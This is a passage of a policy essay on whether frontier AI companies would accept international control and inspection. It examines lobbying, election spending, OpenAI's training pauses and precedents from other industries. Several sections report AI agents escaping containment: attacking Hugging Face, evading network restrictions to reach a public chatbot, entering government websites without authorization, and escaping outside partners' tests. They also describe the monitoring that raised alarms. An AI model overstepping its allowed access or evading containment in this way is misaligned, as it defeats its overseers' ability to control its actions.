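Governments could offer cash instead, but paying 82% of Anthropic's listing price would cost $1.23 trillion for that company alone. They could pay less by threatening to ban training without compensation. An investor who refused the offer would then expect much less than 82%, so she might accept a modest sum. Owners might reasonably regard such a treaty as another form of expropriation.

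An investor who fears seizure also has cheaper options than a treaty. She could support a gift like the 5% of OpenAI that Altman discussed, which would leave her with 950 and be worthwhile if it cut the chance of seizure from 30% to less than about 23%. She could also pay for lobbying or sell her shares. A joint project has to be better for her than all of these options, as well as doing nothing.

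Governments would be most tempted to seize a company that had succeeded, but the example treats the chance of seizure as unrelated to the value of the stake. Suppose Calder has a 30% chance of building AGI, and the investor's stake is worth 2,400 if it does and 400 if it doesn't. The average is still 1,000. If Washington seizes Calder only when it succeeds, and again pays 40% of the stake's value, the investor can expect 0.3 × 960 + 0.7 × 400 = 568. The overall chance of seizure is still 30%, but she should now accept a much lower offer.

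Investors also have to consider that a treaty might not last. If there were a 10% chance that a later Congress would abandon the project and leave an investor with nothing, an offer of 900 would be worth only 810 to her, slightly less than the 820 she could expect from waiting. This example leaves out the danger from AI itself. An investor who thought the AI race could kill her might accept far less than 820 for a project that made AI safer, but one who thought the danger was exaggerated would not.

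Investors also would not necessarily make the decision. Anthropic's founders may care more about running their company than about its price, and the trustees who elect most of its directors should be indifferent to the price. A generous offer might therefore satisfy Amazon and Google without persuading the people who control the company, though the trustees might accept even a poor offer if they thought the project would make AI safer.

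## Do the companies' actions match their calls?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked for limits that could cost the companies' owners a lot of money. They may be sincere, but critics have offered less flattering explanations. Each explanation would lead us to expect different behavior from a company when a rule is close to becoming law.

### Four explanations of the same speech

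Suppose Calder's chief executive calls for a world agency that can limit frontier training. If the call reflects **sincere alarm**, Calder should slow down when its own models misbehave and accept binding rules that cost it money. It should become more willing to do both as its models get more dangerous.

She may instead want to **constrain competitors**. Calder would then support rules that others find harder to meet, such as expensive certification or chip controls aimed at Lanting, and oppose rules that would mainly burden Calder.

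Her speech could also be **cheap talk**. If she thinks no such agency will ever exist, asking for one makes Calder look responsible without requiring it to give anything up. Calder would then be vague about the details, spend nothing to help create the agency, and oppose the rules that might actually pass.

Finally, she may want **protection from harsher national rules**. She can more easily persuade a state legislator to wait if a better federal or global standard is supposedly coming. If this is her motive, we would expect her to be most enthusiastic when a strict bill is advancing, and to prefer a weak national law that overrides strong state ones.

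These motives can coexist, and Calder's chief executive, lobbyists and engineers may not share them.

### Which actions tell us something

A company's support for a binding rule at home is better evidence of sincerity than its support for a distant world agency, because the rule might pass and the company would then have to obey it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we initially think Calder's chief executive is as likely to be sincere as not. If nine in ten sincere executives would endorse a world agency, but so would six in ten insincere ones, her endorsement should raise our estimate only to 60%. If six in ten sincere executives would endorse a strict bill due for a vote next month, but only one in ten insincere ones would, her endorsement of the bill should raise our estimate to about 86%.

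A company might support a bill because it would also bind competitors. A pause that Calder imposes only on itself is better evidence that it isn't just trying to restrict them.

Calder's spending on chips and training is little evidence of whether its calls are sincere, because if no company can safely stop alone, even a sincere one will keep training larger models. People inside the companies disagree about how far this excuses the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

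The Trump administration has given the companies contradictory advice. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. Asked in October about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

The difficulty of stopping alone may force Calder to keep training, but it doesn't excuse lobbying against a law that would slow its competitors as well. Audits and tests would reduce the American lead only slightly, so it would be a weak defense for Calder to say that Lanting would still be free to race. Spending to fight domestic safety rules is therefore much better evidence of insincerity than spending on data centers.

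### Brussels in 2023 and Sacramento in 2024

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Some lawmakers drafting it wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to European officials in 2022, which TIME obtained and published in June 2023. Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use rather than on the company that built it.

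OpenAI's founders published their proposal for an international inspectorate on May 22, 2023. Two days later, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon said it had no plans to leave. Mistral also lobbied on the Act, and in November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The final law still imposed duties on the most capable models.

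California's SB 1047 came closer to what the companies had said they wanted. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and, starting in 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

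Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken the bill, including dropping a new state agency. It got many of them, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

OpenAI's argument for federal rules would be more convincing if the company had then asked for strict ones. Six months after the veto, it asked the White House for a voluntary federal scheme that would exempt participating companies from state safety laws. A wish to avoid harsher rules explains this sequence better than alarm does. The sequence also fits the view that the founders' call committed them to little, since they had proposed an agency nobody was about to create while the company resisted two laws that legislators were about to vote on. A defender of OpenAI could say that its models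 were much less dangerous then, and that the founders had always wanted to leave such models alone. This defense is reasonable for the European law but weaker for SB 1047, which applied mostly to models larger than any OpenAI had released.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

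The money came from two opposing networks. The larger, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million raised, $75 million of it from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the only candidate it targeted with negative spending. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress.

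In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had never given to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the network's activities. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane advised the network when it was starting. The director of the network's nonprofit arm also told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". OpenAI and the network both denied that the company had provided any money. The director may have been speaking loosely about Brockman, but if even he confused Brockman's money with OpenAI's, legislators probably did too.

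Public First, the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm received at least $20 million from Anthropic and said in June that it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift on elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). One of the network's super PACs raised $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift can help the nonprofit spend more on elections, because the gift can cover advertising on AI policy and leave other donors' money for candidates.

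By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. Leading the Future paid to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. The networks became more cautious as the public turned against data centers, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

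Leading the Future's record is consistent with wanting protection from harsher rules, though that motive would be its donors' and not necessarily OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret. The RAISE Act applies to Anthropic as well, so paying to defend such laws is what a sincerely worried company would do. But Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. The $20 million gift was also small for Anthropic, equal to about four hours of revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026.

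OpenAI employees have opposed their president's politics. Inc. (2026) cites an analysis finding that contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates, less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave. On October 1, Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the network another $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from staff.

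### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has slowed its own work twice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, and OpenAI did not plan to pass the cost on to customers.

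The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, an agent assigned to look up information got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July, but it permanently abandoned the training run involved and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT kept running during the pause.

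During this pause, OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

These are the largest sacrifices any of the companies has visibly made for safety. They restricted only OpenAI, so a wish to hold back competitors can't explain them, and a company that was only talking would not have made them. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is roughly an eighth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, but a competitor in San Francisco may be only weeks behind.

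Still, OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had got into government websites without authorization, and any company's lawyers would want to prevent a repeat. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It was also short of computing power. In early September OpenAI froze new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan because existing customers were using so much, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position may lose less by pausing some of its training if it can use the chips to serve customers instead. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some losses to contain its own models, but they don't show whether it would accept an outsider's order to stop.

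No competitor paused with OpenAI in August. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By late September Anthropic's position had softened, after its own models escaped from tests run by outside partners. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training. Each company slowed down after its own accidents rather than because a competitor had, which supports the companies' claim that voluntary restraint does not spread easily.

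### What OpenAI's new endorsements cost it

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including the ones it had previously declined to support. The timing makes this less impressive as support for binding rules at home, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

Most of the bills also put their main duties on someone other than OpenAI. As Lehane describes them, AB 1864 would make gene-synthesis companies screen orders, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organizations that assess AI risks. SB 1119 would bind OpenAI directly by requiring age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use. Those requirements would be a real burden on ChatGPT, but they have little to do with superintelligence.

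OpenAI's change of position in Illinois is better evidence. It had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, before the legislature passed SB 315, according to Transformer. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions against the man who co-wrote it.

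OpenAI's record in Massachusetts is disputed. Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits there and in other states, and said tech companies have long paid lobbyists to do the opposite of what they say in public. Lehane listed the Massachusetts audits among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both could be right if OpenAI fought an early version and accepted a later one.

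OpenAI has also moved toward a rule it once fought. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required a written safety protocol before training began.

The companies deserve less credit for requesting federal rules than it might seem, because Trump has rejected new federal AI rules and said in September that he did not want a safety deal with China. Asking Washington for mandatory limits therefore carries almost as little risk for them as asking for a world agency. But a company that only wanted protection from harsh federal rules had little reason to ask for any in 2026, because none were coming. The threat of harsh rules came from the states, so the companies' conduct there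 is the better test.

### The record, company by company

| | Stated position | Costliest supporting act | Clearest contrary act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shared limits on superintelligence and mandatory federal rules | Paused training of its strongest models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | A law to pace the frontier, then coordination with rivals | Gave at least $20 million to a group that promotes AI regulation | Saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 |
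| Google DeepMind | A US standards body, and a pause if everyone joins | Is helping to set up the Standards Authority | Google opposed SB 1047 |
| Microsoft | American leadership through wide use of AI | | Lobbied to shift the EU's strictest duties to companies that use its models |
| Meta | Open models and light rules, to beat China | | Opposed SB 1047 and funds committees for state elections |
| xAI | Musk has called for the industry to slow down | Musk publicly supported SB 1047 | Musk founded it in the year he called for a six-month pause |
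| Nvidia | The world should build on American chips | Will make smaller cloud companies verify who uses its chips | Has pressed Washington to allow chip sales to China |

None of the supporting actions gives another country any control over frontier AI. They are evidence of how much the companies fear the technology, but only indirect evidence of whether the companies would share it.

Until early 2026, **OpenAI** acted like a company that wanted protection from state and European rules and found it easy to praise a distant international agency. Since the summer, alarm explains more of its actions, especially the pauses. Some of the change came from employees and some from accidents the company could not ignore. Its lobbying could still return to its earlier pattern if the accidents stop. The best test would be whether OpenAI supports a strict state bill early, while its lobbyists can still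 affect the result.

**Anthropic's** actions come closest to matching its words. It has supported laws that bind itself and funded people who want more of them. But it also wants chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hurt its competitors more than itself, so its record is consistent with both alarm about AI and a wish to constrain competitors. Its refusal to call for a ban on open-weight models suggests alarm more than self-interest, since a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competition. Its failure to slow down in August is only weak evidence against alarm, since OpenAI paused because of its own accident.

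**Google DeepMind** is harder to judge because Hassabis has made the appeals while Google has done the lobbying. Hassabis may well be sincere, but Google's opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 requests to the White House look like attempts to protect itself from harsher rules. The Standards Authority could reflect sincerity or self-protection, since it takes real effort to set up but would answer to no government.

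**Microsoft** has asked for little that would restrain it, so comparing its actions with its calls reveals little about its sincerity. Its European lobbying and its defense of open weights both suit its business of selling AI services to as many customers as possible.

**Meta** has argued for light regulation, and its spending has been consistent with that position. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company had put $65 million into political committees for state elections.

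For **xAI**, nearly all the evidence is about Musk. He supported SB 1047 more than OpenAI, Google or Meta did, even though doing so went against his own company's interests. But he also called for a pause and started a frontier developer in the same year, which at least added a competitor to the race. xAI has so far made no documented sacrifice as a result of his 2026 appeal, so until it does, the safest reading is that the appeal is just talk.

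**Nvidia** doesn't claim to want limits on frontier AI. It announced its checks on cloud customers shortly before Congress questioned Huang about China, so fear of stricter export rules is enough to explain them. The checks could still help an international inspectorate, which would need to know who was using the chips.

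## How other industries have treated international control

No government has asked a frontier AI company to admit foreign inspectors or hand its research to a joint project, so the companies' record on domestic laws is only a partial guide to how they would respond. Four other industries have faced demands closer to these. American chemical makers helped design inspections of their own plants, while drug companies resisted similar inspections. DuPont first opposed limits on one of its products, then supported them. American telephone and telegraph companies became part-owners of an international satellite venture.

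### Chemical makers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans chemical weapons. It sends international inspectors into commercial plants because nearly all the ingredients of these weapons also have ordinary uses. For example, one solvent used in ballpoint pen ink is a single step away from mustard gas.

After the First World War, American chemical companies that had made poison gas lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Yet by 1978 the industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a complete ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives three reasons: the association's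 members no longer made chemical weapons, they expected a better treaty if they helped write it, and opposing a ban would have looked terrible. Winzoski's *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (2011) puts most weight on the industry's image, which had suffered from the scandal over Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military sprayed in Vietnam.

The companies worried most about losing trade secrets, since the inspectors would include citizens of countries with competing firms. Industry experts therefore helped negotiators write the inspection rules. Inspectors must give 120 hours' notice before visiting a plant that makes common industrial chemicals on the treaty's list, finish within 24 hours, and come at most twice a year. Under an arrangement called managed access, managers can cover sensitive equipment and the host government can negotiate over what inspectors see. The association's president,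 Fred Webber, testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that it had also tested the procedures repeatedly in real plants.

In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft mainly covered plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The industry wanted random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would have spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. The US government liked the idea at first but narrowed it because inspectors might have gained access to secret military sites.

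The companies also had a financial reason to want ratification, because the treaty restricts members' trade with non-members in some chemicals. An industry estimate in the Congressional Record (1997) put the possible loss at $600 million a year, or about 1% of American chemical exports.

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the association represented just 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who had argued that large companies cope well with regulation, which keeps smaller ones out of their markets. Webber testified that only about 200 sites would face both reporting and inspection, and that the association's members owned most of them. The companies asking for the treaty would therefore have hosted most of the inspectors, though the treaty could also have kept smaller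 competitors out of their markets.

On April 24, 1997, the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. It would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, calls the chemical industry's endorsement crucial. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, agree that it helped, because lobbyists could tell senators that the inspections would not expose trade secrets. But their account also shows that the industry could do little alone. By late August 1996, Republican staff had begun refusing to meet its lobbyists, and the White House withdrew the treaty that September to avoid defeat.

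Two days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, only 56 senators firmly supported it, 11 fewer than it needed. The Senate approved it after retired generals endorsed it and President Clinton made large concessions, including a reorganization of the State Department that Senator Jesse Helms had long wanted. The Senate also attached 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country, although the chemical industry had already accepted the treaty's own protections.

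### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In January 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add them. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents the largest American drug companies, supported the goal in a May 1996 statement but then asked for limits that would have made inspections rare. Under its proposal, inspectors could come only after a formal accusation and a three-quarters vote of a governing council. Six governments on a council of 20 could therefore have blocked an inspection. The inspected company would have had the final say on what counted as a secret.

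Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Tucker explains that a military arsenal of nerve gas takes tons of material and a large plant, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax would be enough for a weapon, and a small fermentor could produce that much within weeks. The same equipment makes vaccines, antibiotics and beer. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what a company was growing and why, which could be a drug company's most valuable secret. Tucker cites an estimate that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion.

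In 1997 the drug companies' trade group, PhRMA, and the main biotechnology trade group both supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The same lobby accepted inspectors under this treaty but resisted them under another at almost the same time, probably because the inspectors would see different things under each.

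Tucker also blames the US government. It invited the chemical makers to advise its negotiators in 1978, and the two sides learned to trust each other. It largely left the drug companies out. In January 1998 the government proposed its own rules, which excluded random visits but allowed "clarification visits" to resolve doubts about what a country had declared. PhRMA, which the White House had not consulted, feared that hostile governments would use these visits to spy on or harass companies. That July, PhRMA's president and the heads of other trade groups complained in a letter to the national security adviser, Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld.

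Later drafts addressed some of these fears. In a joint paper, FAS and PhRMA noted that a government could take any measures it thought necessary to protect confidential information during a visit, and that inspectors would have to respect them. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, still rejected the protocol on July 25, 2001, and the talks collapsed, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The talks had worked by consensus, so no vote took place. Mahley said the text would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk, according to the State Department's International Information Programs.

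It is hard to know how much the drug companies contributed to the protocol's rejection. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefense research to protect, and might have opposed the protocol even if every drug company had supported it. The industry's influence was partly indirect, because the protections it demanded made inspections less likely to catch cheating, and the administration then cited weak verification as a reason to reject the whole text. An AI company could undermine an inspectorate in the same way, by asking for one exemption after another without opposing it in public.

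Some people in the drug industry thought monitoring could be done without exposing company secrets, as earlier experts had argued. CSIS (2004), a Washington research center, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, but the protocol had been abandoned three years earlier.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer, with a quarter of the world market, according to Dialogue Earth. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

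DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed further regulation of them for more than a decade. It said in 1986 that it had seen no harm in waiting because it expected any damage to be gradual and the science to be settled fairly soon. That same year it changed its position and supported international limits. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. This went further than American CFC producers and users had wanted, since in 1986 they had asked only for a limit on growth. But DuPont's support had removed the most likely source of American opposition, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988.

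Historians and critics disagree about why DuPont changed. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that profit was an important reason. CFCs were becoming less profitable, promising alternatives existed, and a treaty offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and to the threat of domestic regulation. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when few other countries had, and another American rule could have hurt DuPont without affecting its foreign competitors.

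A Greenpeace report, *Du Pont*, is much harsher, claiming that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for replacements once regulation came. This would explain why DuPont identified one substitute for its main refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But DuPont then opposed regulation for six more years and cut back its research on substitutes when the threat of new rules faded, which seems odd for a company waiting to profit from a ban.

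The events of March 1988 give some support to DuPont's own explanation. Early that month, its chairman told three senators who wanted the company to stop making CFCs that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within three weeks, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had fallen over much of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs. The new evidence seems to have changed the company's position, though having a substitute surely made that easier. By 1988 profit and science both favored a phase-out, and the public record does not show which mattered more to the people who made the decision.

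Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations came to have a "pervasive, even hegemonic" influence over ozone policy. Producers wanted a limit on growth but got cuts, which suggests that corporations did not have that much influence.

### American carriers and Comsat

American telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, earned money by sending messages overseas by undersea cable and radio. Satellites threatened part of that business. AT&T, the largest carrier, had launched its own experimental satellite in July 1962 and wanted the carriers to own whatever satellite system came next.

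In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, Congress decided to build a satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" through a new private company, Comsat. Half of its stock was for communications carriers and half for the public. The carriers elected six of the 15 directors, the public shareholders another six, and the president appointed three. When the shares went on sale in 1964, AT&T bought 29% of the company.

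The opposition came from senators who thought the carriers were getting too much. Their leader, Estes Kefauver, held up the bill with a filibuster. In an interview with Seavey (1985), Bernard Fensterwald, who worked for Kefauver, recalled that the main issue was antitrust. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee wanted the State Department to conduct or supervise all foreign negotiations about the system. The Senate rejected his amendment by 56 votes to 19 on August 13, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Move On Satellite*. The Senate ended the filibuster the next day by 63 votes to 27, and passed the bill that week by 66 to 11. Comsat could now conduct its own business negotiations abroad, with the State Department advising on foreign policy.

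A company history dates Comsat's founding to February 1, 1963 (Comsat 1978). The following year Comsat became the American member of Intelsat, whose structure has since inspired one plan for a joint AI project. American telecommunications carriers did not block international ownership, because they received much of the American share, kept their cables, and could sell satellite circuits to their own customers.

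The carriers' stance mattered because AT&T had much of the necessary money and expertise. But they could not have built the system alone, because the government controlled the rockets. They also had no satellite business to give up, since the first commercial satellite came three years after the act passed.

### The cases compared on five conditions

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could affect whether an industry supports international control. A condition gets 1 point if it favored support, half a point if it partly did, and none if it did not. The scores are rough judgments.

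| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled activity | Not a business: 1 | Not a business: 1 | A small part of DuPont's business: ½ | A new rival to the carriers' cables: ½ |
| Substitute | None needed: 1 | None needed: 1 | Patented but not yet on sale: ½ | Cables: 1 |
| Foreign rivals | Same rules, with trade limits on outsiders: 1 | Same rules, if their countries joined: ½ | Same treaty, with trade limits on outsiders: 1 | Allies joined, the Soviet Union did not: ½ |
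| Trade secrets | Some risk, which rules could reduce: ½ | Great risk: 0 | Little risk: 1 | Partners shared some technology: ½ |
| Profitable role for owners | Kept: 1 | Kept: 1 | Kept: 1 | Kept: 1 |
| Total | 4½ | 3½ | 4 | 3½ |
| What the industry did | Sponsored the treaty | Resisted inspections | Opposed limits, then supported them | Became part-owner |

The total score is a poor guide to how companies respond, since the drug companies and the carriers both score 3½, but the drug companies resisted and the carriers joined. The protocol is the only case with a zero, which suggests that one serious threat to a company's value can outweigh several favorable conditions. The ozone case shows that timing matters too. DuPont already had its patent while it was still opposing regulation, and it changed its position only after the ozone hole and the threat of American rules changed its expectations.

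Four cases can't prove much more than this. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Only one industry here resisted to the end, so anything peculiar to drug companies in the 1990s could look like a general rule. The cases are also well known because negotiations got far enough to be studied, and a treaty that an industry killed at the start would leave a much thinner record. The five conditions also leave out factors that may have mattered, including the chemical makers' wish to repair their reputation and the trust they had built with American negotiators.

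### AI companies under inspection

The same conditions look much worse for AI companies, especially in a joint project.

| | Inspection with binding limits | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled activity | Frontier training, the core business: 0 | Frontier training, the core business: 0 |
| Substitute | Models within the limit: ½ | The project owns the next model: 0 |
| Foreign rivals | Same rules only if China joins: ½ | Same rules only if China joins: ½ |
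| Trade secrets | Inspectors come close to the weights: 0 | The company hands them over: 0 |
| Profitable role for owners | Kept: 1 | A fee or a minority stake: ½ |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for outside checks and limits, although these scores would predict that AI companies would resist inspection harder than the drug companies did. OpenAI's founders asked for an international inspectorate before any government had proposed to impose one on them. One possible reason is that the companies' leaders fear their own product. The chemical makers wanted to keep their products out of weapons, but they did not think an ordinary chemical plant might escape their control. Another possible reason, suggested by OpenAI's earlier lobbying, is that companies find inspection easy to support until someone writes the rules. PhRMA likewise supported the goals of the biological weapons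 protocol, even though drug companies resisted inspection.

Some companies depend on the controlled activity more than others do. Alphabet could lose a year of frontier progress and still earn a great deal from advertising, much as DuPont could stay in business without CFCs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have asked most insistently for limits, have no comparable business to fall back on, so they are among the companies that a strict limit would hurt most.

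Protecting trade secrets looks like the hardest problem, and in this respect an AI model is more like a drug company's microbe than a chemical plant. An inspector may learn something useful by walking through a plant but can't carry it away. A microbe, like a model's weights, is easy to carry, can be copied, and may hold much of a product's value. If Calder's unreleased model were the size of Kimi K3, its weights would fit on an ordinary portable hard drive, and Calder could lose the result of its $10 billion training run in a single theft.

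Managed access could reduce this risk. Inspectors could bring their own tests to Calder's data center, run them on Calder's machines in a room with no outside connection, and leave with only the scores. Calder would see the tests, so the inspectors would need new ones each time. Calder could also record every command the inspectors typed. The inspectors would not learn everything about how Calder had trained the model, just as chemical inspectors do not see everything.

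The chemical makers gained confidence in such rules by trying them out. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step toward such a trial, but they don't work for a rival government. A closer equivalent would be a trial inspection by a team that included Chinese experts, using an old model that Calder could risk losing. Fifteen years passed between the chemical makers' first support for a ban and the signing of the treaty. The AI companies expect to have much less time, so they would have to start such trials before governments agreed on anything.

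Foreign rivals matter during ratification as well as negotiation. The chemical makers lobbied the Senate to ratify the chemical treaty partly because their exports would suffer if the United States stayed out. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive by allowing members to buy advanced chips, or sell frontier models, only within the group. If Calder earned 40% of its revenue abroad and half of that came from member countries, a Senate vote against the agreement would put 20% of its revenue at risk. That would be a far stronger incentive than the 1% of exports the chemical makers thought they might lose. But the United States would have to accept a rule that could be used against its own companies, as it did in the chemical treaty.

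A **substitute** is harder to find. DuPont's substitute cooled refrigerators without destroying ozone. The equivalent would be a safer kind of AI that customers wanted as much as the current kind, and a company that had one would have good reason to campaign for strict rules. A company that was good at post-training might also support a limit on perplexity, because the limit would hurt its competitors more. But an AI system that became just as capable through post-training could be just as dangerous.

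### AI companies in a joint project

Comsat is the most encouraging precedent for a joint project, but it gave private owners far more ownership and control than the current plans for AI would. Comsat was entirely private and initially held about 60% of Intelsat. The carriers owned half of Comsat, so they indirectly held about 30% of Intelsat, with AT&T alone holding about 17%. MacAskill's plan would limit private investors to a combined 23%, without votes. To match what the carriers got, he would have to let private owners hold most of the American share and choose most of the directors who decided how to vote it. Other governments would probably object, as Senator Kefauver did to Comsat.

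Congress also created Comsat before anyone had a commercial satellite business. A joint AI project would come after companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and sold shares on the promise of future models. Even if the companies combined only for the "final steps", as Hassabis suggested, their investors would see the project as a business in which they already had a stake.

Some companies would have more to gain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could rent data centers to the project and Nvidia could sell it chips, although Google would also have to give up DeepMind's frontier work. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from others, so they would have to offer researchers and model weights instead.

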